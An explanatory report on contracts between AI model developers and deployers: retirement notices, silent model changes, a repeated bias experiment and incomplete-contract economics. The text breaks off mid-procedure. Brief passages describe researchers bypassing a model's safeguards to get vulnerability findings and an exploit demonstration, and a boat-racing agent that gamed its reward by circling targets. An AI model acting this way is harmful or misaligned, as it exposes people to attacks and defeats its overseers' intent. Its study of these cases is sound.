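# Contracts between AI developers and deployers when the model keeps changing

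## What does a deployer buy, and what can change after signing?

A small number of companies train large AI models and run them in data centres. Other organisations pay to send in text, images or speech and get an answer back. The developer (called the "provider" in EU law and some papers) is the company that trains a model and usually runs it for others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product, service or decisions. Sometimes an integrator comes between them, a firm that builds a system on someone else's model and sells that system.

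The deployer buys access. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, grants customers a non-exclusive right to use its "Services" in its services agreement of May 2025. It defines "Services" to cover its whole business offering and names no particular model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of the Claude models, follow the same pattern. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) read the public terms of five developers and a hosting company and found no clause that guarantees a stable model.

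In a hypothetical case from June 2025, a group of six hospitals wants software that reads a patient's notes and writes a half-page summary for the doctor on the next shift. The group's engineers choose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and write the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 into their code. The date at the end makes this a pinned identifier, a name meant to refer to one fixed version. An alias is a general name that the developer points at newer models as they come out. The expensive work comes next, when doctors compare several hundred summaries with the full charts, engineers rewrite the instructions until the model stops leaving out drug allergies, and a safety board approves the result. The group would have to repeat much of that work for any other model.

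### Three ways to reach the same model

The group can sign with OpenAI itself. Its software then calls OpenAI's servers, and notices about the model arrive in the group's own inbox.

It can also go through a cloud platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both rent out other companies' models alongside storage and computing, which suits a hospital that already keeps its records with them. But the platform keeps its own calendar. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the rules for models launched since September 2026 on its model service, Bedrock, only the retirement dates on Bedrock's own model card count, and these may differ from the developer's. (AWS makes an exception for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms.)

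Retirement dates for the same model version can differ widely between providers. Microsoft retired gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on 31 March 2026 and automatically moved standard deployments to the newer GPT-5.1. OpenAI is keeping the same version available on its own servers until 14 January 2027. Two hospitals that had picked the same version on the same day could therefore have spent the summer of 2026 with different models writing their summaries. Microsoft's customers can turn off the automatic upgrade, but their software then stops working on the retirement date. AWS does not upgrade customers automatically, and requests fail after the end date.

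A cloud customer also deals with two companies. AWS bills for Anthropic's model through its marketplace under Anthropic's name, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* page. An older version of Anthropic's terms required Bedrock customers to accept that Anthropic was not responsible for Bedrock and that changes to it might materially affect their use of the model. Those customers also had to follow AWS's policies.

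The third route is to buy through an integrator. Suppose the hospital group buys a finished summarising tool from the firm that supplies its medical-records software. The group's contract is with that firm, which has its own contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement excludes third-party rights, so the hospitals have no rights under it. OpenAI sends notices to its customer, the integrator, so the doctors learn that a different model is summarising their notes only if the integrator passes the news on.

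Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses. If the group downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, no outside company can swap, filter or retire it, so Facchini leaves these models out of a theory about changes that a third party controls. The group decides when the model changes, but it also takes on the servers, the security and the repair work, and people can still discover new flaws in a model that never changes. A deployer who rents such a model from a host doesn't get this control. Facchini reached DeepSeek's models through the hosting company Together AI, which removed one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, from its shared service on 14 May 2026.

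### The layers of the agreement

Whichever route the hospitals take, their agreement will be spread across several documents. For a direct customer of OpenAI, the order form sets out what the customer is buying, for how long, and any minimum spend, and it prevails if it conflicts with the other documents. Next in precedence are the terms for specific services, then the general agreement, and then the company's policies, including the usage policy on what customers may do with the models. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise override its general terms for the product in question.

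The order form is the hardest layer of the contract for the developer to change. OpenAI may update its general agreement on reasonable notice, and promises at least thirty days if it judges that the update materially affects the customer. These updates do not apply to an order form that both sides signed earlier, unless a change in the law requires them. Customers who ordered through a web page lack this protection, because it covers only signed forms. It also excludes updates related to a service or feature that OpenAI launched after the signing, which apply from the customer's first use. The replacement for a retired model will often have launched after the order form was signed, so the hospital group may lose its protection on the day it migrates, though its lawyers could argue about whether a new model counts as a new "service or feature".

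Standard terms are easier to change. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to change them thirty days after posting the new text, or immediately if the law has changed. The usage policy is part of the same agreement, and Anthropic says it will email customers when it updates either document. A buyer with enough bargaining power can get more stable terms. In its 2025 terms for government bodies that buy through a reseller, Anthropic attached to the order the version of its service terms in force on the start date.

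The hospital group must also sign a separate healthcare addendum, because OpenAI forbids customers to send it health information protected by HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, without one. Some OpenAI services remain off limits for patient data even with the addendum, so the group has to check whether each replacement model is allowed to process that data.

The loosest layer is the online documentation, web pages that the developer can edit at any time. They describe its models, list their identifiers and state how much warning it gives before retiring one. Both parties nevertheless have obligations tied to these pages. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require customers to use its programming interfaces in line with the documentation. OpenAI in turn warrants that the service will materially conform to the documentation, which the agreement defines as whatever OpenAI supplies or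 makes public, without mentioning a date. If OpenAI rewrites a page, the standard for its own warranty arguably changes too. The warranty does not promise accurate summaries, and the customer alone is responsible for judging whether the output is accurate and fit for the purpose.

### What can change

Six things can change between the signature and the end of the term:

- Behaviour. Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter, one that may block harmless requests, according to Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.
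- Known risks. In June 2026 the US government apparently came to believe that there was a way round Fable 5's safeguards, as the company recounts in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- Capabilities. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI opened outbound phone calling to every organisation that uses its Live API, its interface for voice, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.
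- Permitted uses. In one revision of its usage policy Anthropic singled out certain "high-risk use cases" for additional treatment, as it explains in Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*.
- Price. When a launch offer ended on 31 August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 on Bedrock went from $2 to $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and from $10 to $15 per million of output, the rates in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list.
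- Availability. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for all customers on 12 June 2026 and brought it back on 1 July, as Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reported.

Three of these six examples come from a single episode, and changes tend to arrive together. The government's order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The company disputed the seriousness of the risk because the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, but deployers still lost access. If the hospital group had built on Fable 5, its summaries would have stopped for nineteen days, and it could not have claimed for the loss because Anthropic excludes liability for suspensions of this kind. When the model came back, it had a new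 filter.

Customers can lose capabilities as well as gain them. Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples, and a hospital might well do this with notes written in its own style. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, and from 6 January 2027 even the last active customers will be unable to start new jobs. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also retires the tuned versions. If the group had tuned its GPT-4o, it would lose the tuned model on 14 January, eight days after the service stopped letting it tune another.

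Staying on an old model can cost money too. AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* reference page describes a late phase in the lifecycle of some models when users "should expect higher pricing".

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini sorts changes to a served model into two kinds, depending on whether the identifier still names the same model. In version drift it does, but the developer changes how it serves the model, for instance through new infrastructure, a different safety filter or other default settings. Fable 5's return with unchanged weights is a documented case. In product drift, the developer replaces the model behind the identifier, redirects requests to another model, or retires the model. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

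Deployers notice some of these changes much sooner than others. When a developer shuts a model down, requests fail and the deployer soon finds out. After a redirect or a new filter, answers keep arriving under the old name, and Facchini found that such changes were recorded, if at all, on the developer's website and not in the response. The hospitals' pinned identifier gives some protection against a silent redirect but none against version drift, because that changes everything around the model.

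### The first replacement

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on 14 January 2027 and recommended gpt-6-luna as a replacement. This three-month notice period is also the group's evaluation window, the time in which it can test the two models side by side. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both and compare outputs, response times and cost.

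Suppose the doctors run the comparison and find that the new summaries are shorter and more fluent but put allergies in the last line. The group signed a two-year order form with a minimum spend, and five months remain. Under the agreement with OpenAI, a customer may leave if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, as long as it decides within five business days of the notice. It is unclear whether that covers a better model that writes worse summaries for this one purpose. If the group does leave, the rest of its minimum spend becomes due immediately unless it is terminating "for cause", and the agreement leaves open whether this would qualify.

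Economists call an agreement like this an incomplete contract because it does not specify what happens in every event that matters. Some gaps were hard to avoid, since in June 2025 nobody could have written a clause about how gpt-6-luna would summarise a chart.

A relational contract is an arrangement that both sides keep because they value future dealings with each other, not because a court would enforce it. If OpenAI's staff help the hospitals rework their instructions for the new model, they will probably be doing it to keep the customer. The same is probably true if they find the hospitals dedicated capacity to keep using the old model past January, which the company offers only "in some cases".

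## How often do models change, and what do developers promise about it?

A deployer who builds on a pinned model should expect to lose it within one to two years. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4.1 was retired twelve months after the date in its identifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The hospital group's version of GPT-4o will have lasted an unusually long twenty-nine months. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 with an introductory price meant to run until 31 December, but began sending its requests to a newer model after only eight weeks. A two-year order form like the hospitals' will usually outlast the model the customer had in mind when signing.

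Version drift is harder to count because developers seldom say when it happens. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Customers can't look up when this last happened. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Facchini reports that they found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models. Some behaviour seems steadier. Chen, Kirshner, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2025), also cited by Facchini, found an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 largely consistent on 18 biases known from managers' decisions.

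### The same test, a year apart

Facchini ran the same experiment three times over thirteen months. The experiment was about fairness audits, but its design is also useful to buyers because it sends identical prompts to the same model name a year apart.

Facchini told each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, gave it a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names suggested a man or a woman from one of six groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). The university was either Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or a less prestigious one in one of the same three countries. Facchini ran each of the 216 combinations 25 times, or 5,400 calls for one model and one pitch. The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. The second was exactly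 a year later. In the third, on 18 and 19 October 2026, six models each judged six pitches. The three waves totaled 248,400 calls.

By the second wave, three of the four original models were no longer available where Facchini had accessed them. Together AI had dropped DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service in mid-May 2026, Mistral retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash the next day. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name, but a month after the second wave, OpenAI announced that it would retire this model too, on 14 January 2027.

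GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so any bias would appear in the amounts it gave. On average, it gave founders from the three elite universities €16,950 more than the others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. The advantage of founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared. The penalty for studying in China rather than the United States shrank by 60 per cent, and the penalty for studying in Britain shrank by 79 per cent. Five weeks after the September test, the same model produced almost the same education gap, so the drop over the year doesn't look like ordinary variation between runs.

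The statistical evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The fall in the education gap is significant if every call counts as a separate observation. But calls about the same founder's name resemble each other, so Facchini's stricter test groups them by name. On that test, none of the nine effects changed significantly on its own after correction for multiple comparisons, but testing all nine together did show a significant change (p = 0.005). So the pattern of bias probably changed, though it's hard to say which part.

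The cause is also unknown. In 2025 Facchini's software did not record which model had answered, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month. OpenAI may have changed its infrastructure or default settings, or it may have put a different model behind the name. The change could have come at any point in the year between the 2025 wave and the two waves in the autumn of 2026. The result also comes from a single task, so the hospital group can't infer from a shift in how a model values start-up founders whether summaries of patient notes would have shifted too. But the group has a reason not to treat its 2025 approval as permanent just because the identifier is the same.

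### What the successors did

Facchini then compared each of the four original models with the replacement its developer offered. The overall pattern of effects differed significantly in all four pairs. But the preference for elite universities was positive in all sixteen runs on the original pitch, and it held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the October wave.

DeepSeek's successor shows how this can mislead a deployer. The old model gave funded founders from elite universities €30,435 more than other funded founders, and the new one gave them only €9,403 more. A fund that monitored only the size of its investments would have reported that the bias had dropped by two thirds. But the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, because the new model funded founders from elite universities much more often and other founders about as often as before.

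In three of the four pairs, the models were tested a year apart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of changing models from the effect of elapsed time. The two OpenAI models were tested on the same day. The successor's education gap was nearly twice as large, at €24,987 against €12,966, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Facchini also developed the theory and three of the four hypotheses after seeing the data from the first two waves, so these results are better read as consistent with the theory than as a test of it.

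The October repeats are a reason not to treat every change in results as drift. GPT-5.6 Sol's education gap halved in five weeks, but it had also moved by a similar amount within a single run in September. Claude Fable 5.1's gap grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over the same period, and this change passed the stricter test. Facchini still couldn't say whether Anthropic had changed something or the model simply varies that much, because each model had only one repeat. A deployer with a much smaller test set would find it even harder to tell.

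### Notice on paper and in practice

Facchini went through the public documentation, policies and terms of the five developers and Together AI on 29 October 2026 to find out what the companies commit to, and sorted 43 passages into seven categories. One person sorted them with help from a language model, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. But the companies' pages largely confirm the main entries and add some cases that Facchini did not cover.

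| Company | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | Notice given in particular cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Six months for GPT-5 and o3, three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026 |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
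| Google | None | Three and a half months for gemini-2.0-flash, no earlier changelog entry for the redirect of gemini-3.7-flash |

"Generally available" means that the developer offers the model as a finished product. Developers give less notice before retiring previews, and OpenAI may give about two weeks.

Facchini could compare policy with practice in two cases, and both times the company gave half the notice it had promised. Mistral announced the end of mistral-large-2411 on 27 February 2026 and retired it on 31 May. OpenAI gave three months' notice for a batch of models that included GPT-4.1 and the hospital group's GPT-4o. OpenAI's policy allows it to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason. The hospital group could have expected its evaluation window to run until April 2027, but it got until mid-January.

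Two cases are too few to conclude that developers don't keep their word, and the wider record is more mixed. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for the GPT-5 models and o3. It also gave six months for gpt-5.3-codex, a specialised coding model for which it promises only three. Anthropic has kept to its minimum of 60 days' notice in all eleven retirement announcements on its page, which go back to September 2024.

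Other entries appear to show less notice than the developer's policy promises. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* gives at least one month's notice, even for experimental models. Yet on 29 September 2026 Mistral listed OCR 4.0, its model for reading text from documents, as deprecated, with retirement the next day. It may have warned customers earlier through some other channel. Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview eleven days ahead, while the policy that Facchini later read gives previews two weeks.

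Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. This date is more useful to a deployer than the 60 days' notice, because the deployer knows it when signing the contract. Five models listed as active in an early-2026 copy of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* have since received a retirement date, and none was retired earlier than the copy had listed. However, Anthropic labels the earliest dates "tentative".

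The promises have been getting weaker. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, and it now gives the minimum or a day or two more. A footnote in an old copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* justifies a 60-day notice period for the Claude 1 models by their limited usage, which suggests that 60 days was then the exception. In early 2026 Anthropic still promised to email every affected customer. Now it emails only those with active deployments on its own API, and advises customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. A hospital that uses a cloud platform could therefore miss the announcement.

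Four of the six companies let customers pin a fixed version, but their promises about these versions are limited too. Facchini judged that only Anthropic promises without restriction that the version will stay the same. Anthropic's promise still excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Mistral's current policy comes close, ruling out "silent updates" to generally available models. Customers who use a Mistral alias lack this protection, and Mistral warns them that behaviour and price may change without their noticing.

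Almost none of this is in the contracts. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or requires notice of changes to a particular one, and Anthropic's commercial terms are consistent with this. They incorporate several other documents by name, including the usage policy and the model pricing page, but not the deprecations page. The 60 days' notice for retiring a model therefore appears only in documentation, which Anthropic can rewrite at any time. The terms let Anthropic end the whole agreement without cause on 30 days' notice, half of what it promises for retiring one model.

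### Nineteen days without Fable 5

None of these notice periods helped customers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. The company received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, and it announced the shutdown and apologized to customers the same day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller explanation. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When the government learned of their report, it placed the model under export controls. Anthropic then cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

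Anthropic's later tests supported its first objection, that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. These results come from a company that was arguing that the order against it was unnecessary. Anthropic got the model back into service by working with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous, rather than by winning the argument. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

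The new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer who tested Fable 5 in its first three days and returned in July would have found the same name and weights, but some answers would now have come from a different model. Anthropic restored access on its own platforms on 1 July and said only that the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

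The commercial terms treat such an interruption as a suspension, and the promise of 60 days' notice covers only retirement. For a suspension, Anthropic must make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice. It may suspend service when the law prohibits providing it or when supplying a customer would become materially more expensive. Choosing another developer would not have removed the risk, since the agreement the hospital group signed in 2025 allows OpenAI to suspend access when the law requires it, without prior notice if reasonably necessary.

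### The right to leave

Under terms like these, a deployer who dislikes a change can leave. An Anthropic customer may end the agreement at any time by giving notice, although a customer with a signed spending commitment would have to check its order form for additional terms. OpenAI's customers have only the narrower exit described earlier. Facchini found that Google reserves the right to discontinue any programming interface at any time without liability, while Mistral must give its customers "reasonable" notice, with no number of days specified. Together AI guarantees stability only if an order form provides for it.

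The deployer can't insist on keeping the old model. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and its terms give customers no right to object. Suing for the cost of the move isn't promising either, because Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and "as available", excludes the cost of buying a substitute from damages, and caps other damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's cap is similar. If the hospitals' doctors have to compare several hundred summaries with the charts again, the hospitals pay for their time.

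OpenAI also warrants in its agreement that the service will materially conform to its documentation, which includes the six-month notice period. The hospital group's lawyers could claim that three months' notice for GPT-4o broke that warranty. If they were right and OpenAI did not fix the breach within thirty days, the group could terminate for cause and avoid paying the rest of its minimum spend. The argument has obvious weaknesses, because a promise about notice is arguably not a description of how the service works, and the notice policy has an exception for safety and compliance. Even if the argument succeeded, GPT-4o would still shut down in January unless OpenAI agreed to sell the hospitals dedicated capacity.

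Facchini read only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms in private. The US federal government has written its own procurement clause on model changes, and Zava (2026) recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private buyers copy it.

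## Why can the contract not settle these changes in advance?

A buyer can get better clauses than those in the public terms, such as the evaluation window that Zava recommends. But no set of clauses will cover everything that can happen to a model over a two-year term. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly with coal mines, printers and insurance agents in mind. Their theory of incomplete contracts explains why contracts have gaps and what those gaps cost the side that has spent money relying on the deal.

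### Where the gaps come from

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists the usual reasons why parties leave something out of a contract. They did not foresee it, could not describe it, found it too expensive to write down, or knew that no court could establish whether it had happened.

The Fable 5 shutdown was unforeseen. A deployer who signed up on the day of release might have worried about outages, but hardly about an order barring foreign nationals from one commercial model. The suspension clause in Anthropic's terms still covered the shutdown because it is not written around specific events. A broad clause like this provides for unforeseen events by setting out in advance who decides, and in this case the deployers bore the loss.

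The hospital group's problem with its summaries is different, because anyone could have foreseen that a new model would write differently. The group's lawyers could have asked for allergies in the first two lines, a limit of 200 words, and at most one missing drug per hundred notes. Each of those terms needs a test set, someone to run it, an allowance for chance and a remedy. The contract would also need terms for abbreviations, the order of the diagnoses and how the model handles a doctor's "possible pneumonia". OpenAI would have to negotiate such a list with every customer, even though the same model serves all of them.

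A developer also has a deeper reason to refuse. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The scoring rule had a gap, so the system learned to circle round the targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such gaps "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and think they arise for much the same reasons as gaps in contracts. Designers can't think of everything, thinking through more cases costs money, and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a score.

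They do not discuss warranties, but their argument about making AI systems do what people intend applies to warranties too. A developer that cannot fully specify the behaviour it wants, even for its own training runs, has no complete specification to copy into a customer's contract. It can test the model and publish the results. If it warranted that the model will never omit an allergy, it would be making a promise about millions of notes on which nobody has tested the model. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's refusal to promise accurate summaries, but a weaker defence of promising no minimum accuracy at all, since a developer could agree to refund fees whenever the error rate on an agreed test rises above a set level.

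In employment contracts, law and custom fill many of these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her way, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases. Courts also supply missing terms in contracts between companies, but a developer that sells its service "as is" excludes many of those terms.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also mention gaps that a party leaves on purpose, because asking for a clause would reveal something the other side does not know. A developer's staff, for example, probably have a better idea than any customer of when a model will become too expensive to keep running.

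### Knowing and proving

Something is observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if one of them can also prove it to a court or arbitrator. The hospital's doctors may all agree that the summaries got worse in the spring, and OpenAI's account manager may privately agree, yet the group may have no evidence that would persuade an arbitrator. Even Facchini, with thousands of calls to GPT-4.1, could not show on the stricter test that any one effect had changed.

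Settling changes in advance is even harder when only one side knows the facts. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a developer that can send requests to a cheaper model without telling the customer. The better model also gives some bad answers, so a bad answer doesn't tell the customer for certain which model was used. The usual remedy is to pay for results, but the paper shows that this can fail when the customer has the right to leave.

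Suppose a customer pays for each success and stops once the task is done, as someone trying to prove a single theorem would. The developer gets one payment however many attempts it makes, so it wants cheap attempts. In benchmark data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 per cent of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 per cent, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run, so a developer on these terms would do better with Sonnet. Paying a large sum only if every answer is good also fails. If the customer leaves after the first bad answer, the developer never gets paid, and it has no reason to bear the cost of the better model.

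Velasevic and colleagues design a payment that works no matter when the customer leaves. The payment depends on how strongly all the results together point to the better model rather than the cheaper one. The customer has to set aside more money when the two models are hard to tell apart. The customer also needs a usable measure of quality and enough bargaining power to decide how it pays, and a hospital group on OpenAI's standard terms does not have that power.

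### Hold-up

Incomplete contracts are more than a nuisance because the two sides can't simply fill each gap when they come to it. By then, one of them has usually spent money on something that is worth little elsewhere.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), explains this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their long-term contract sets the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from another mine would cost the plant a lot. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's sunk investment to extract better terms. A hospital group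 whose instructions, tests and approvals all fit one model is in much the same position as the plant.

The idea of hold-up comes from Oliver Williamson and from Klein, Crawford and Alchian in the 1970s. Williamson was mostly concerned with the waste in the later bargaining. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) assumed instead that the two sides know the same facts, renegotiate at no cost and always reach an efficient deal. Even then, hold-up does damage, because a party that expects it invests too little at the start. Hart later dropped the assumption of efficient renegotiation, partly because people who feel cheated may respond by shading their performance.

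In a simple example, a deployer must spend $70,000 to adapt its product to a certain model. The adapted product is worth $100,000 to the deployer if it keeps that model and $30,000 if it must switch to another. The contract does not guarantee that the model will stay available, so after the deployer has spent the $70,000, the two sides must agree on a price for keeping it. For simplicity, serving the model costs the developer nothing.

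Once the deployer has spent 70 adapting its product, staying together is worth 100 and parting is worth 30, so a deal creates a gain of 70. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties split such a gain equally. The deployer gets 65, made up of the 30 it could have had anyway plus half the gain, and the developer gets the other 35. The cost of adapting the product doesn't affect the bargaining because the deployer has already spent it, so the deployer ends up losing 5. The deployer foresees this loss and never adapts the product, and the two sides lose the net value of 30 that they could have shared.

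Now suppose switching is easier, and the product would be worth 50 with another model. The gain from staying falls to 50. The deployer gets 50 plus half of that gain, or 75, which is 5 more than its costs, so it invests. In general, if the product would be worth x with another model, the deployer gets 50 + x/2 and invests when x is above 40.

Easy switching also benefits the developer, which earns 25 from a deployer that invests instead of nothing from one that stays away. But once the deployer has spent its 70, the developer would rather make switching hard again and earn 35. A promise of easy switching therefore has to bind the developer before the deployer invests. The notice periods in developers' documentation do not bind the developers, who can rewrite those pages.

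The example also gives a way to value notice, data export and portability. With six months' notice instead of three, the hospitals have time to test a replacement properly, so switching is worth more to them. Data export lets them reuse their logged requests, the doctors' corrections and the notes they used for tuning with another developer's model. Portability lets them move their instructions and test software without having to redo them. The deployer in the example is 5 better off because it could switch, even though it never does.

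Equal shares are an assumption, though Grossman and Hart expect their results to hold for many other splits. A deployer with an outside option of 30 would invest if it expected more than four-sevenths of the gain. A deployer that expected a smaller share would invest only if it could leave more easily.

Each extra party whose consent the investor needs makes the problem worse. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef on a yacht who can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must reach a deal with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs a deal only with the tycoon, because the skipper is replaceable. He expects half, or 120, so he learns it.

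A deployer that buys through an integrator may have the chef's problem. If it can replace neither the integrator nor the developer, and the three share the gain equally, it receives about 53 when switching is worth 30 and about 67 when switching is worth 50. Raising the value of switching to 50 was enough for a direct customer, but it is not enough here.

The parties could also specify the investment itself in the contract. Hart points out that hold-up then does no harm, because one side can pay for the investment in advance. If the developer paid 10 towards the deployer's adaptation costs, the deployer would again end up 5 ahead and the developer would again keep 25. But the developer can check an invoice for engineers' time more easily than how carefully the doctors compared the summaries with the charts. A deployer can also avoid depending on one supplier, as a power plant can by building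 at an equal distance from several mines. A hospital group could do this by keeping its software working with two developers' models, at extra cost.

All of this assumes the two sides bargain one to one. Large developers mostly sell at posted prices and do not calculate each hospital group's sunk costs. The closest equivalent in the AI agreements is probably the higher price that AWS tells users to expect late in the life of some models, which is paid by customers who have not managed to move to another model.

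### Do people behave this way?

People invest more often than the theory implies. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. A seller could spend 8 to raise the value of a unit to the buyer from 10 to 22. Without a contract, a selfish buyer would then offer almost nothing, so the seller should never invest, yet sellers invested in 41.5 per cent of pairs. The figure rose to 90.9 per cent when the buyer held a binding option, which let it buy at 15 or not at all. When the buyer could also ignore the option and make its own offer, the figure was 67.2 per cent, although a selfish buyer would always ignore the option.

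Yao and colleagues then had AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play the same game with instructions to maximise profit. In the main games every seller invested under the binding option, and none did without a contract or under the option that the buyer could ignore. The comparison with humans is rough, because the human figures come from a separate study with its own procedures and the agents played one-off games. Still, it suggests that a company that hands its purchasing to such agents should rely less on the other side's restraint. In an AI agreement the deployer is usually the one that invests, so the equivalent of the binding option would be a right to keep the old model until a set date at a set price, which the developer could not refuse.

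### Deciding what the contract leaves open

Since some gaps will remain, someone has to decide what happens in them. Grossman and Hart divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. For example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, the printer decides whether to do it, because the printer owns the press. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding these residual control rights. Hart and Moore define ownership more simply, as the right to keep other people away from the asset.

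When the developer hosts the model, the assets are the weights and the computers that run them. If the agreement does not specify which safety filter to use or how long to keep a version, the developer decides. It would have that power even if its terms did not mention suspension or retirement.

The power plant can escape hold-up by buying the mine. The plant's owner can then order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. But the manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better ways to run the mine, because the new owner can take part of the gain. Under the theory, control should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more, counting only the investment that the contract cannot specify. Few deployers could buy a developer, and on this reasoning doing so would often be a bad idea, because a developer that expected its customers to take the gains would put less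 work into its next model.

Owning the asset also achieves little if only the other party can run it. Hart makes this point about an indispensable mine manager, and it applies to a hospital group that downloads a model's weights but has no engineers who can keep the model working.

A deployer can ask for control over particular decisions instead. Grossman and Hart consider a contract that lets the power plant choose where the mine digs, and find this reasonable for any single decision. They argue for ownership because there are too many such decisions to list. A deployer may need only a few rights, such as the right to postpone an upgrade.

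### Could a cleverer contract do better?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, found a weakness in this theory. It assumes that the parties can foresee hold-up and work out what it will cost them. If so, they can also put probabilities on their possible gains and losses, even when they can't describe the events that would cause them. In June 2025 the hospital group could not have described gpt-6-luna, but by the theory's own assumptions it could have estimated how much a future model might be worth to it. The contract can then refer to those amounts, and the parties can fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole proved that, under fairly general conditions, the parties do as well this way as if they had been able to describe everything in advance.

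The parties must still have a reason to report the amounts truthfully. Hart describes a procedure for the coal mine that would also work for an old model. Suppose the price of keeping the model depends on what it costs the developer to run. Both sides know that the cost is 20, but neither could prove it in court. The contract sets out these steps:

1. The developer states its cost. It is tempted to say 40.
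2. The deployer accepts this or challenges it by naming a lower figure, here 20.
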